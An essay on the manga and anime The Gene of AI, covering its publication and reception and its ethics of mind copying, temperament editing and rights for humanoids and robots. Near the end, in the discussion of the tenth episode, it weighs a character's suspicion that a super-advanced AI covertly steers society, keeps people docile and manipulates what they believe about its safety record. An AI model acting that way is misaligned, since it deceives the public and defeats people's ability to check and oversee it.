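# Kyuri Yamada's manga The Gene of AI and its ethics of humanoid AI

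## Kyuri Yamada, the three manga series and the anime

*The Gene of AI* (*AI no Idenshi*) is a science fiction manga by the Japanese artist Kyuri Yamada. Its main character is a doctor who treats humanoids, artificial people who look and think like humans and have the same legal rights. The first series ran in a weekly boys' magazine from 2015 to 2017. Yamada returned to the same world in *Red Queen* (2017–2019) and *Blue Age* (2020–2024). The studio Madhouse adapted the first series into a television anime in 2023. In many of the stories, parents and married couples have to make urgent decisions about problems that philosophers usually discuss through thought experiments, such as whether a person restored from a copy is still the same person.

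Yamada used to report on the IT industry. An earlier work, *The Catcher in the Binary*, is a set of short comics about digital technology whose title plays on J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. In Animehunch's *The Gene Of AI Editor Talks About The Manga’s English Release*, Ichiro Miyazaki, the manga's editor at the publisher Akita Shoten, says Yamada planned *The Gene of AI* as a one-shot, a single complete story, but the editor-in-chief liked it so much that he told Yamada to keep writing. Yamada's years in IT journalism also gave the editors confidence that stories about AI would feel authentic. Miyazaki joined Akita Shoten in 2016, after the serial started in November 2015, so he is presumably passing on what colleagues told him. Yamada has also written the story for a manga companion to the film *Shin Kamen Rider*, according to Anime News Network's user-edited page *Kyūri YAMADA*.

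The Japanese title contains two puns that are lost in English. The "AI" is read as *ai*, which is also the Japanese word for love. The middle character of *idenshi*, the word for gene, normally means "transmit". Yamada replaces it with one that sounds the same but means "electricity", so the second half of the word spells "electron". In *AI の遺電子*, a review for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, Atsushi Keyaki (欅, 2019) guesses that the love pun is intended and senses a message in the altered character. Allen Moody, who reviewed the anime in THEM Anime Reviews' *The Gene of AI*, was put off by the English title and wondered what a gene of AI could be.

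### The doctor and his cases

Hikaru Sudo is a human doctor who runs a clinic for humanoids. His assistant, the nurse Risa Higuchi, is a humanoid, and in the anime she was once his patient. Under the name Moggadeet, Sudo also secretly sees patients who can't go to a doctor openly, and he performs illegal procedures. He does this to stay close to the black market, where a missing copy of his mother's mind might turn up. His mother, a humanoid, let strangers make the copy when he was a child.

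Most chapters stand alone. Somebody brings a problem to the clinic, and Sudo and the people around the patient have to work out what to do about it. Fukuchi, Osawa and Miyamoto (福地, 大澤 and 宮本, 2020) give examples ranging from light to serious in *『AI の遺電子』に学ぶ未来構想術*, the introduction to a special issue on imagining the future with Yamada's help. A humanoid training to perform *rakugo*, comic storytelling by one seated person, asks Sudo for the ability to feel hungry, so as to mime slurping noodles more convincingly. A researcher agonises over leaving scholarly work to an AI. Another humanoid has given up trying to break through a fixed lifespan and has founded a religion instead.

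Nearly everyone who describes the series compares it to *Black Jack*, Osamu Tezuka's manga about a brilliant surgeon without a licence. Keyaki calls Yamada's work a modern version of it, citing the false name, the devotion to a mother, and a shared warmth and slightly moral tone. Fukuchi and colleagues use the comparison to introduce the series to readers who don't know it. English-language critics make it too. Jones, in *The Gene of AI*, a series of episode reviews for Anime News Network, describes Sudo as "like Black Jack for androids". The comparison is fair, but it can exaggerate how much of Sudo's work takes place outside the medical system, where Tezuka's surgeon works. Sudo has a respectable day job, and many of his patients simply walk in. Jones pointed out that Moggadeet had mattered in only the first of the opening three episodes.

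Miyazaki says that Yamada deliberately writes the climaxes so that they don't push one answer on the reader. As an editor promoting a new release, he has a reason to say that, but people with nothing to sell read the work the same way. The manga artist Yumiko Shirai, writing for the jury on the Japan Media Arts Festival's *AI no idenshi* page, admired dialogue and panel layouts that keep some distance from principles and opinions, which lets readers take a story in several ways. Jones liked the anime for leaving questions unanswered. When Animehunch asked Miyazaki what North American readers should take away, he said that what matters most in the end is the desire to understand others, and love. That is his own summary, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the moral of the stories.

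### Humanoids, industrial robots and super-advanced AI

In the near future, humanoids make up about 10% of the population. They hold jobs, marry and bring up children. Moody notes that in the anime, some humanoids adopt human children and some human couples adopt humanoid ones. Humanoids have organic bodies and electronic brains, which Moody suggests makes them cyborgs with the usual parts reversed. Without opening the head, people can tell them from humans only by their elliptical pupils, which reminded Jones of goats.

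Because a humanoid's brain is electronic, its mind can in principle be copied, stored or edited, and much of the law in this world exists to stop people from doing so privately. Keyaki notes that humanoids' intelligence and physical ability are limited so that they don't necessarily outdo humans at anything, and Jones took a conversation in the anime's second episode to imply that their makers chose this to keep them human. Moody couldn't see why a person with an electronic brain would have trouble with drink or drugs, since addiction in humans depends on the chemistry of synapses. Perhaps a designer who wanted humanoids to live as humans do would have copied that weakness too, but Moody is right that it needs some explaining.

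Industrial robots are a separate class of machine that people make for work, for entertainment, or to comfort someone who has been hurt. They do not have human rights. Some look like machines, but the anime also has a talking teddy bear, a doll-like robot named Perm, and a handsome male robot whom a young woman leases as a live-in boyfriend. The human-looking ones wear collars with what seems to be a power symbol. Moody observes that nobody in the anime ever buys or leases a humanoid, and that the industrial robots could easily pass a Turing test, meaning they could hold a conversation well enough for a person to take them for human. So looking human or talking fluently does not give a robot rights, a fact that characters with feelings for a robot repeatedly confront.

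The super-advanced AIs stand above both. States operate them, and humans cannot always follow their reasoning. One of these AIs, Michi, appears in the anime as a boy with yellow eyes.

Two reviewers independently asked what humanoids are for if industrial robots can do the work and even provide company. Keyaki found it one of the most interesting things about the manga that Yamada never says outright. James Beckett (2023) was less impressed. In *The Summer 2023 Anime Preview Guide*, a set of first impressions by four Anime News Network critics, he could not see how society would get from today's chatbots to artificial citizens with families in less than a couple of centuries. Keyaki reports that the manga gives part of an answer. A super-advanced AI, not a human engineer, completed the development of humanoids, though why it did so is harder to explain.

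The people in the stories have changed far less than their machines. Keyaki remarks that the common sense, values and ethics of both humans and humanoids are much the same as ours. Yamada needs this similarity because readers have to recognise what the patients are worried about. The setting is full of small, dull consequences of technology. In a scene that several critics singled out, Sudo tries to take the wheel of his car, and the car tells him that his insurance covers only automated driving.

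### Publication and awards

Akita Shoten published all three series. The first ran in *Weekly Shonen Champion*, where Yamada had to produce a complete story every week, and the later two ran in the monthly *Bessatsu Shonen Champion*. Pineda (2022), in *Kyūri Yamada's AI no Idenshi Sci-Fi Manga Gets TV Anime at Madhouse*, covers their history up to the anime's announcement, when *Blue Age* was still running.

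| Series | Serialised | Volumes |
|---|---|---|
| *The Gene of AI* | November 2015 – August 2017 | 8 |
| *Red Queen* | October 2017 – June 2019 | 5 |
| *Blue Age* | July 2020 – October 2024 | 9 |

*Red Queen* follows Sudo's search for his mother's copied personality. *Blue Age* is set earlier, when Sudo was a young doctor training at a hospital and had no clinic of his own. It returns to the medical cases of the first series, now from a trainee's point of view. Pineda calls it a second sequel, which is true of the order in which Yamada drew the series, but its story takes place first.

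Recognition came while the first series was still running. The 2017 edition of *Kono Manga ga Sugoi!* ("This Manga Is Amazing!"), a yearly guide from the publisher Takarajimasha, placed it 14th among manga for male readers. A larger honour followed, the Excellence Award in the manga division of the 21st Japan Media Arts Festival. Accounts differ over the year. Fukuchi and colleagues put the award in 2017, but the winners became public in March 2018, and 2018 is the better date. (March 2018 still belongs to Japan's fiscal year 2017, which is probably where the earlier date comes from.)

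In the jury's reasons on the festival's page, Shirai writes that the science fiction and the human drama depend on each other throughout the series. She was most astonished that Yamada managed this in a complete story each week. One juror thought another volume would make the work even more interesting. Shirai also found something sad in humanoids who must live within human limits. Miyazaki's view that Yamada's past as an IT journalist shows in the work also appears on the page.

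### The anime

Madhouse announced the adaptation in December 2022. Yuzo Sato, whose earlier work includes the gambling series *Akagi*, directed it, and Ryunosuke Kingetsu wrote the scripts. Twelve episodes aired in Japan between July 8 and September 30, 2023. Some listings say July 7 because the first episode aired at 1:53 a.m., which the broadcaster counted as part of the previous night. Crunchyroll streamed the anime outside East Asia.

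Sato and Kingetsu kept the manga's casebook form, usually with a couple of patients per episode. In the anime's first case, a humanoid wife catches a virus when her husband has an illegal backup made of her mind. The Media Arts Festival had chosen the same case to represent the manga.

The clearest change concerns Sudo's mother. Keyaki says that manga readers learn only gradually that she is the reason for what Sudo does, whereas the anime begins with her. Kaiser (2023) describes the opening in *The Gene of AI*, a review of the first episode for the site Anime Feminist. Ayaka Sudo signs away the right to copy her neural net, the pattern that makes up her mind, in return for treatment that will save her son's life. The people who copied it then disappear, and she takes the blame for the crime. The story jumps 25 years to her son, now a doctor. Viewers therefore know from the first minutes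 why a cautious man breaks the law, and they watch every case with that in mind. In the final episode, Sudo sets off abroad to look for the copy, a search that Yamada recounts in *Red Queen*.

This frame gave the season a shape, but critics who watched to the end did not much like it. Jones found the last episode awkward and transitional, "like a lid that doesn't quite fit its container", and would have preferred a few more self-contained stories. Jones also called Sudo a flat character, interesting mainly for his ties to other people. Moody objected on moral grounds that Sudo treats Risa coldly and lends his clinic to a dubious colleague for the sake of a copy that neither brought him up nor went to prison for him. The objection is reasonable, but it takes a position on how far a copy counts as the person, which the first episode leaves open. Moody found Risa by far the most sympathetic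 character.

Almost all the critics found the visuals weak. Nicholas Dupree, another of the four critics in the preview guide, called the animation "barely functional" at its best and found the crying scenes almost comical. Beckett complained of bland direction and flat artwork. Caitlin Moore, in the same guide, thought the settings seemed unintentionally sterile. Kaiser found the look perfunctory for a Madhouse production and thought there were too many computer-generated foetuses. Jones blamed a common problem in the industry, where too few people draw too many cartoons for too little money.

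Critics liked the writing much more than the visuals, and those who disliked the visuals were often the warmest about it. Moore was glad that the first episode skipped the question of whether artificial beings can really think and feel, and went straight to how a family is affected when one member loses a few weeks of memory. Richard Eisenbeis, the fourth preview critic, liked that AI in the story has been mostly good for society, with the problems in the details. Dupree said he would probably have loved it as a script.

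Reviewers disagreed about how subtle the anime was. Beckett compared the first episode's delicacy to that of a hammer hitting a tower of wooden blocks, and Jones considered it thinly disguised introductory philosophy. Kaiser praised the same episode's light touch, citing the breakfast that the mother cooks differently during the weeks she later forgets, and that her daughter finds especially delicious. Both reactions seem right only if one separates the dialogue, in which characters do explain their world to each other, from the domestic detail.

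Some critics objected to the content. Kaiser was wary that nearly every adult woman in the first episode was either a mother or a possible love interest. Kara Dennison, in Otaku USA Magazine's *How The Gene of AI Dives into Human Problems*, faulted the episode "Tuning", in which treatment makes a violent young pianist happier but his playing loses something. Dennison calls this a myth about mental health, since looking after one's mind does not make one less creative. Jones, reviewing the episode for Anime News Network, praised it for staying thoughtful when it could easily have preached. The two judgements are compatible because Dennison's point is about human patients, and a story can handle its characters with care and still leave viewers with a false belief about medicine.

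By the end of the season, Jones considered the anime a "hidden gem", with modest production and unremarkable characters but consistently engaging ideas. The blogger Guardian Enzo (2023), in *AI no Idenshi*, thought it would have to be seriously considered among the year's best. Few people seem to have noticed the series, though. Only 51 users had rated it on Anime News Network's *The Gene of AI (TV)* page, with an average of about 6.4 out of 10, and Moody thought it deserved far more attention than it had received. When the last episode aired, Jones saw no sign of a second season.

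### The English edition

Dupree had ended his review by hoping that someone would license the manga. The first official English translation came out almost three years later, on May 1, 2026, on emaqi, a digital manga service that sells only in North America. The date comes from the company's press release, reprinted in full in Otaku News' *emaqi Announcing Spring 2026 Manga Exclusives* (2026), and Miyazaki's interview with Animehunch confirms that the release went ahead that month.

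According to Miyazaki, emaqi's staff approached Akita Shoten first, saying that AI was under active discussion in North America and that this manga had been exploring the subject for more than ten years. Hazra, in *Emaqi Releases Izakaya of Extinct Animals, The Gene of AI, More Manga*, describes emaqi's owner, Orange, as an AI localization company, and Otaku News introduced the press release with a note that it does not condone emaqi's use of AI translation. Neither outlet reports how much of *The Gene of AI* was machine-translated. Miyazaki instead says that he was impressed by the care Orange's staff took with the work, and that he and Yamada have been in close and frequent contact with them.

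Miyazaki also has the impression that readers increasingly ask whether stories that once looked like distant science fiction could happen soon. He offers no figures, and the questions interviewers now ask him may have influenced this impression. He hopes that readers who can get an instant answer from an AI will still value the process of reaching one. When he spoke, Akita Shoten and emaqi had not decided whether to publish *Red Queen* and *Blue Age* in English, and he said the decision would depend on how readers responded to the first series.

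## Copying, repairing and altering a humanoid's mind

In the backup case, which opens the anime, a husband illegally copies his humanoid wife's mind, which leaves her with a virus that will slowly kill her. In the anime he is also a humanoid, and the couple have adopted a human daughter. Sudo, working as Moggadeet, offers to overwrite the wife's memory with the copy, which is virus-free. This would remove the virus but also erase her memories of everything since the copy was made.

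At first, little seems likely to be lost. According to Magic Planet Anime's *Seasonal First Impressions*, the copy is a week old and the couple are willing to go ahead. Then Sudo presses them on whether the woman who wakes up will be the same person, and the wife has second thoughts. Both of them change their minds more than once. In the end she refuses to let Sudo restore the copy until the virus has killed her. Eisenbeis attributes the refusal to fear of death as much as anything else. Her waiting adds to the time missing from the copy, which is probably why Kaiser writes of one lost week and Eisenbeis of about a month.

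Her choice to wait makes sense if she doesn't know whether she would survive the operation. If she would, waiting means losing some more memories and having a miserable few weeks. But if the restored woman would be somebody else, operating at once would kill her a few weeks sooner than waiting would.

When the wife wakes, her family tell her that she has been in a coma. Her husband is simply happy to have her back. Her daughter remembers a month in which the two of them grew closer, but the mother has no memory of it and has even gone back to her old recipe for scrambled eggs. Jones found the reunion bittersweet. The episode leaves open whether the daughter has her mother back and whether the family were right to lie.

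It is also unclear who agreed to the copy. Magic Planet Anime says the couple arranged it together, while Eisenbeis and the Japan Media Arts Festival attribute it to the husband. The dying wife does set the terms of the restoration, but the restored woman remembers nothing after the copying. From her point of view she never made that decision, and the coma story keeps her from learning that there was one to make. Her family answer the question of who she is for her because they want to spare her the pain of facing it.

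### Is the restored wife the same person?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known modern case for saying yes. On the psychological view that Parfit develops there, a person continues to exist through overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. The cause of the continuity need not be the normal one, so a machine that reproduces the pattern will do, provided that only one candidate comes out at the other end. The restored wife passes this test easily. She is the woman whom the husband had copied, and she has a gap in her memory, as people with amnesia do. (Parfit also thought that survival in the strict sense matters less than people suppose, and that the continuity is what they should care about.)

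The answer "Yes, apart from the lost weeks" overlooks what the dying wife faces during those weeks. Parfit discusses sleeping pills that erase a person's memory of the last half hour before sleep. Someone who has taken one and is still awake remembers their past, but nobody will wake up tomorrow remembering that half hour. Parfit grants that tomorrow's self is then, in some respects, like another person. The dying wife is in that position for weeks. The continuity that would comfort her connects her self on the day of the copying to her restored self, but doesn't include her as she is during those weeks.

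Bernard Williams gave the classic argument against treating a copy as the original in "Personal Identity and Individuation" (1957). He imagines a man called Charles who wakes up with the character of Guy Fawkes and what seem to be Fawkes's memories. If that were enough to make Charles Fawkes, the same thing could happen to his brother Robert, and then both would be Fawkes. Since two men can't be one man, even an exact resemblance doesn't make either of them Fawkes. A backup can produce duplicates in the same way, and in the anime it has. Sudo tells the family about the Crying Man, a series of humanoids restored from a single file who keep turning up with crime rings in the Middle East. By this reasoning, the woman who wakes is a successor who closely resembles the wife. Dupree, writing alongside Eisenbeis, interpreted the ending that way, with the girl seeing her mother die and getting back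 an identical personality that is not the same person.

Williams, however, thought that a person needs the same body over time, and the wife keeps hers, since Sudo writes the copy back into her own head. The argument therefore proves that the file can't be what makes her the same woman, but not that she is gone. To say that she died, one has to add that a person is a particular run of a mind, which ends for good when someone erases it. That position is respectable, but the Fawkes case doesn't establish it.

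Risa's history, told in the eleventh episode, comes much closer to the case that Williams imagined. Her original body dies after a hot-air balloon accident, and Sudo saves her by transplanting her neural net into a new body. Her father has also secretly copied her. The copy, Tu Fui, grows up with him in an abusive home, eventually kills him in self-defence, and comes looking for Risa to take over her life. She can't bring herself to do it, and ends up locked away. Jones thought that the case would be legally simple, because Risa was born first, but that the punishment was still unjust. Risa's body is as new as any copy's, and Tu Fui has years of experience that Risa doesn't share. Tu Fui may not be Risa, but she is clearly a person, and a judge who decided which of them is the original would still have to decide how to treat the other.

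Private copying carries at least 30 years in prison. According to Magic Planet Anime, the law is meant to protect the "sanctity of personality", an aim that depends on doubts like those above, and to prevent a form of human trafficking in which criminals duplicate one person for years. The trafficking argument is much stronger, because it holds whichever view of identity is correct. Eisenbeis suggested a further reason, the damage to a child in the daughter's position. Ordinary amnesia could hurt a child in a similar way, and no law could forbid it. But after the backup is used, the daughter has also lost her mother once already and must hide that loss from the restored mother.

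### Tuning a violent child

In the episode "Tuning", Sudo has to change a patient's temperament without altering his memories. Yuta, a humanoid schoolboy, is a brilliant pianist who loses control of his emotions and gets into fights. Dennison notes that the piano seems to be the only thing that brings him peace, and that he neglects eating and making friends to play. His mother wonders whether he is ill or this is just how he is. Sudo asks Jay, his medical AI, for a diagnosis, and Jay recommends adjusting the boy's emotions directly.

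Sudo is uneasy about the treatment. According to Guardian Enzo's blog, Lost in Anime, Sudo tells Risa that he expects the mother to agree to it and that this is a shame. The mother agrees, and he carries out the treatment. Yuta stops fighting, gets on with his classmates and no longer gets angry when his mother interrupts his practice. He also says his playing may sound different now.

How much he has lost is uncertain. Dennison's objection to the episode assumes that the music lacks something. Jones allowed that it might not have changed, and added that a perceived loss can be as real to someone as an actual one. The blog Anime Rants, in a 2023 review of the fifth to seventh episodes, describes a move from raw passion to calm, which need not be a loss. Nobody in the episode names a condition, but Jones read Yuta as autistic, and the Anime Rants reviewer thought of medication for ADHD.

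On Parfit's view, the boy who leaves the clinic is clearly Yuta. He has the same memories, the same mother and the same piano. If Sudo has replaced anything, it is Yuta's character, and a theory of identity gives little help in judging that. A more useful test is whether the change serves what the patient himself cares about. Yuta is frustrated that he can't always control himself, so the tuning gives him something he wants. But he also loves the piano, and the tuning may have taken something away from his playing. If he had come out calm but indifferent to music, it would be natural to say that his mother had exchanged one child for another. He comes out calm and still plays, though he is unsure how he sounds, so the change falls short of replacement, but only narrowly.

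Yuta's mother made the decision. Lost in Anime argued that she and Sudo changed him for the benefit of the people around him, herself included. That seems only half right, since Yuta benefits too, by having friends for the first time. Jones had a better complaint, that tuning wasn't the only option. Behavioural therapy was possible, and a reader of Lost in Anime suggested a music school. Parents have to make medical decisions for children, but a parent who can rewrite a child's temperament in an afternoon has less reason to try slower methods first, and the child can't take part in the decision as an equal.

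Risa shows what such a child might say later. When she was a baby, her mother had her hair colour changed so that it wouldn't match her father's. Jones considered this hardly a grave sin. Risa is now grown up and her mother is dead, but she is still furious that her mother "made me without asking, changed me without asking, then died without asking". If Risa can resent a change of hair colour for that long, Yuta may one day object to having his temper altered.

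An adult's consent doesn't settle every ethical question either. The other patient in "Tuning", Matsumura, comes to Sudo with insomnia and nightmares, and Sudo discovers that somebody overwrote Matsumura's memories six years earlier. Matsumura, then an alcoholic with a record of petty crime, had gone for a cure to Seto, a humanoid who runs an illicit clinic. Seto gave him false memories of an old friend who keeps him on the right track and to whom he regularly sends money, which goes to Seto. Matsumura now has a wife, a child and a steady life. Anime Rants judged the treatment questionable but not unethical, because he had agreed to it. But he no longer remembers agreeing, so he can't reconsider, complain about the fee or stop paying. Sudo dislikes the deceit most, according to Jones, though he concedes that medicine has no perfect answers.

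In the episode "Human", an elderly humanoid named Kenji Goto has a head injury and cannot speak for himself. His son Satoshi keeps putting off the treatment, saying that his father would not have wanted help from a super-advanced AI, but the family is hesitating because Kenji was abusive. A representative of the campaign group Humanoid Rights Japan pushes them until they give in. Sudo heals Kenji, who wakes up shouting and attacks Satoshi. Jones could see no good ethical argument for leaving Kenji untreated, however much one sympathises with Satoshi, and that must be right. Still, the case sits awkwardly beside that of Yuta, a violent boy whom Sudo adjusts at his mother's request, because Sudo restores Kenji's mind without changing his violent temper.

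### Hunger, lifespan and other built-in limits

Most of Sudo's patients want him to repair or remove something, but the apprentice rakugo performer asks to feel hunger, a new discomfort, for the sake of his act. Fukuchi and colleagues count this among the small problems in the series, and consent is straightforward because an adult is asking for something for himself, for reasons he can explain. He chooses to suffer a little for his art, whereas Yuta's mother relieved Yuta of some suffering, possibly at the expense of his art, without giving him a choice. A doctor who thinks of medicine only as removing discomfort would misjudge the apprentice's request and might treat Yuta too readily.

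Sudo could conceivably add hunger as a limit, but the humanoid who founds a religion cannot get rid of his fixed lifespan. Humans also die and have founded religions, but unlike theirs, his lifespan was chosen by someone, which gives him a grievance as well as a fear. Religion is a strange response to a grievance because it can reconcile people to a rule that the rule's makers could in principle change, so his new faith can be read as either wisdom or defeat.

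In the anime's second episode, Jun, a humanoid sprinter, worries about how far he can improve. After another runner, Masa, injures his leg, Jun wins the 100 metres and beats his personal best by a wide margin. Lost in Anime's *Second Impressions* quotes Sudo as saying that humans and humanoids both naturally slack off, "which makes it hard to know if you're really doing your best". Jun can't easily tell whether he is held back by a limit his makers built in or by a lack of effort, much as a human runner can't easily tell a physical limit from a lack of effort.

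Yumiko Shirai, writing for the Japan Media Arts Festival jury, drew a general reading from such cases. The humanoids' society restricts functions that would otherwise work normally and obliges them to live "like humans". Shirai saw in them the sadness of humans themselves, who live as part of a society. On this reading, the limits are a metaphor for what everyone gives up to fit in, such as a temper or an unusual talent. The reading suits Yuta very well. Jones, writing about Yuta's episode, similarly speculated that a society might need its members' faults to function and still punish those who step out of line. The reading fits the apprentice less well, because he asks for a human weakness that nobody has imposed on him, which is more comic than sad.

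### Why humanoids have rights and industrial robots do not

Storing a humanoid's mind is a serious crime, but companies can store an industrial robot's as part of their customer service. In the third episode, a woman named Shizuka has lived for seven years with Joe, her leased robot boyfriend. She falls in love with a man and returns Joe to the company, which keeps his memories on a server for five years in case she wants to continue. Lost in Anime's *AI no Idenshi 03* (2023) describes her taking him back in the end without the memories, perhaps out of respect for him. A commenter objected that the woman in the last scene is a new customer, which would mean the company has leased him out again. Either way, a contract covers what happens to Joe's memories, a question that would have been terrible for the humanoid wife.

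Ability can't justify giving humanoids rights that robots lack. In the sixth episode, "Robot", a machine nicknamed Learner studies under an old metalworker so that the craft will outlast him, and within weeks it makes a better knife than he does. The smith, who had doubted that his trade was worth passing on, takes this well and starts improving his own work. Despite its skill, Learner doesn't have the rights that even a humanoid of modest talents has.

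Feeling is a more promising candidate, but the same episode puts it in doubt. Perm, a childlike robot, joins a class of children aged about ten for six months to learn how to care for people. He makes friends and seems to show empathy. He is one of many Perms in different schools, who pool what they learn. At times he becomes withdrawn, and he develops a fear of box cutters that nothing in this classroom explains. His classmates work out that children elsewhere may be treating another Perm badly, and they try harder to cheer him up. Lost in Anime's reviewer wondered whether a machine that counts as a tool could really feel empathy or was just a very good actor. Anime Rants' reviewer thought Perm definitely seemed to have emotions, but was still unsure what viewers were supposed to conclude.

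The children's impression is weak evidence. Keyaki reports that many people who watched WAMOEBA-2, a real robot built to express emotional states, felt that it had emotions. But the same doubt applies to humanoids, whom everyone in the anime accepts as feeling beings largely because of how they talk and behave.

There are many Perms with shared memories, while the law limits each humanoid to one mind in one body. It is easier to give rights, debts and a marriage certificate to someone who exists only once. This is perhaps the best practical reason for the distinction, but it is no reason to think that hurting a Perm doesn't matter. If he can suffer, sharing the memories spreads the harm to Perms at other schools. The reason is also partly circular, since humanoids exist only once because the law forbids copying them.

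This bears on the obvious objection that Yamada seems to have made humanoids persons in the premise, by giving them families, jobs, bad tempers and an almost exactly human appearance. If so, no story about them can help anyone decide whether an artificial being deserves to be treated as a person. Moore, who wrote in the same preview guide as Eisenbeis, praised the first episode for treating humanoids as obviously sentient and the question of their sentience as not worth asking.

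Part of the reply comes from "Human", where viewers learn that humanoids first appeared without equality and won it through a long civil rights struggle. Humanoid Rights Japan still thinks that equality needs defending. Jones suggested that humanoids who regard their rights as precarious would want to seem as human as possible, which would make their likeness to people partly a result of their history. This explanation helps, but viewers still meet humanoids only after the argument over their equality has ended.

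The robot Perm is the better reply to the objection. He gives his classmates much the same evidence that humanoids give everyone else, yet he has no rights. Anyone who accepted the wife in the first episode as a person because she feared dying has to explain why Perm's fear of box cutters should count for less. Nobody in the episode argues for him. Jones observed that up to this point the characters accept the separation between humanoids and other machines without question, and thought the writers had deliberately left it undefined. So the objection holds for the humanoids but fails for the robots, and the harder cases about personhood, oddly, involve the characters whom the law treats as equipment.

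The second patient in "Human" faces the same problem from a humanoid's perspective. He is an office worker with ulcers, worn down by customers who abuse him and question his humanity. His boss hires contractors to apologise in his place, and he goes along and watches two of them use a bizarre comic routine to calm a man who is furious about a shade of beige. Jones thought they were robots running a script. The humanoid asks their supervisor whether they are really human, and the supervisor replies, very politely, that this is confidential.

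## Living under an AI that no one fully understands

A super-advanced AI completed the development of humanoids, and according to Lost in Anime's *AI no Idenshi 10* (2023), a super-advanced AI called Michi also gave them all a fixed lifespan. So when humanoids wonder whether to trust such a machine, they are thinking about something that helped determine what they can do and when they die.

States run the super-advanced AIs, but it is unclear how much the AIs themselves govern. Jones, in *The Gene of AI Episode 10*, describes people accepting Michi's "leadership", and Anime Rants calls Michi the "God" of Japan. Most people in the anime don't seem to mind. Prime Video's synopsis of the tenth episode describes a society in which few remember fearing super AI, although a general unease remains.

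Michi looks like a harmless boy who tends bonsai in a futuristic greenhouse. The Japanese word *michi* can mean "the unknown" as well as "road", and it seems a likelier source for the name than the physicist Michio Kaku, whom a commenter on Lost in Anime suggested. Another commenter thought Michi might be benign, or "benignly neglectful", and noticed that it doesn't seem very interested in making itself more capable. The bonsai may also be a hint, since growers keep the trees small by pruning them, and in the same episode a murderer accuses the super-advanced AIs of doing much the same to society.

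### The murderer and the doctor

In the anime, the murderer is a humanoid brain surgeon named Gohongi, though Keyaki, writing about the manga, calls him only a young man. Gohongi looks up at a surveillance camera and walks out on an operation. In his next scene, he stabs a woman to death in her flat. The police catch him quickly and bring Sudo in to advise on the interrogation.

Gohongi reasonably asks why ordinary life has changed so little in a world with such clever machines, and concludes that the machines want it that way. Lost in Anime points out that machines this intelligent could control people through the media, without drugs or magic beams. In the manga, the killer talks of steering through complicated chains of cause and effect. The line Keyaki quotes has no grammatical subject, which is normal in Japanese, so he could mean that an AI is steering him or that it is steering everyone.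 In the anime, he suspects a conspiracy against everyone and expects the murder to set off a butterfly effect that ends up exposing it. The anime never explains why the victim had to be this woman.

Sudo answers that people run super-advanced AI on trust, which comes from experience rather than understanding. He doesn't claim to know that the AI has left anybody alone, only that people have found they can rely on it. As a doctor, he would be used to this kind of trust. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Scientists still argue about exactly how they work, but patients accept them because so many earlier patients have woken up.

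A good record supports relying on a system for the same sort of job, in the same sort of conditions, where people can see whether the job went well. Keyaki, discussing what it would take to build a mind, separates the ability to solve problems that have an answer from the ability to solve those that don't. A program that plays the board game Go has a record of the first kind, since it either wins or loses. Much of what a state decides is of the second kind, and nobody can rerun the last few decades without Michi to compare the results. Even a perfect record may not carry over to new conditions. Bertrand Russell's example in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) is a chicken fed every day of its life by a man who eventually wrings its neck.

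Gohongi's suspicion raises a further difficulty, because a clever AI, unlike an anaesthetic, might have an interest in seeming safe. One would expect decades of peace and comfort whether Michi is benign or is quietly keeping people docile, so the good record that Sudo relies on is little evidence against the suspicion. It rules out a hostile AI that would act quickly, but not much else. An AI that could influence the media could also influence what people believe the record to be.

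This makes the claim hard to refute, but it doesn't make it likely. Lost in Anime thought that Occam's razor favoured Gohongi, but it seems at least as simple to suppose that people like their lives roughly as they are and that the governments operating the AIs want stability. The part of the argument that led Gohongi to kill is also inconsistent with the rest. If small causes have large effects that nobody can foresee, he can't foresee the effects of a murder. If the AI can foresee them and steers people accordingly, he can't know that it didn't steer him to kill the woman.

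In the episode's other story, Utako Teshigawara, a humanoid and former researcher who knows Sudo, has become a guru. She teaches that the super-advanced AIs are in effect gods, who maintain another plane of existence and guide deserving souls there after death. She too explains why life changes so little, saying that the AIs are spending their energy on the other world. Nothing that anyone in the episode can observe would show whether the AIs are saviours, as she believes, or jailers, as Gohongi does. She also spends her followers' money on anti-ageing treatments for herself. Jones had no patience with her and thought the episode let her off lightly. Lost in Anime was gentler, since her followers are old, sick or bereaved and her teaching gives them hope.

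Jones compared Gohongi to believers in QAnon, who blame their troubles on a secret cabal, and attributed the murder to a selfish wish to be the protagonist of the world. This fits his character, but Michi, unlike QAnon's cabal, exists, and people cannot always follow its reasoning. Jones also called such an AI a fantasy in real life because programs in 2023 couldn't draw the right number of teeth, an argument that is much weaker now. Jones is more persuasive on trust, which any government needs. Cameras are everywhere, and the police find Gohongi alarmingly fast. People who live under such surveillance have some reason to be paranoid, and telling them that the system has worked so far gives them no way to check it or object to it.

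### Tezuka's *Phoenix* and real machine learning

Keyaki was also uneasy about Sudo's answer, and compared the series with another of Tezuka's manga, *Phoenix*. In the future world of *Phoenix*, electronic brains run the administration and the courts, people obey them blindly, and civilisation is wiped out. Keyaki allows that Yamada's characters seem to be getting on well with AI for now, but finds it ironic that obeying judgments one can't understand looks like a return to antiquity, when rulers made decisions by reading the cracks in a tortoise shell.

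The comparison with the tortoise shell is a little unfair to Sudo. The cracks had nothing to do with the harvest, and anyone who honestly compared the predictions with the harvests would eventually have noticed. Sudo says people have checked the AIs in this way. The comparison with *Phoenix* is more worrying. In Tezuka's story, the computers of two cities disagree and order a war, which people could not have predicted from how well each computer had governed its own city.

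Keyaki noted in 2019 that real machine learning already had this problem, because nobody could see how a system arrived at its results. Many researchers, Keyaki added, were working on ways to explain those results. Researchers have since built tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text, but nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches its answers.

### The scholar who hands over the work

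According to Fukuchi and colleagues, Yamada's examples of the friction that arises as a technology spreads through society include a scholar who agonises over leaving research to an AI. This scholar has a more personal reason to care about understanding. Most people who consult an AI want the result. A patient, for example, may not mind if nobody can say why a treatment works, as long as it does. A scholar usually wants to know why an answer is true, and may lose the purpose of the job if an AI reaches that answer by a route no human can follow.

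Scholars already depend on instruments they couldn't build and on papers they haven't checked. But they can learn from a superior AI to improve their own work only if its reasoning, or at least its results, can be made clear to a human. The old metalworker in "Robot" took it well when a machine outdid him and went on to improve his own work, but he could pick up both knives and feel which was better.

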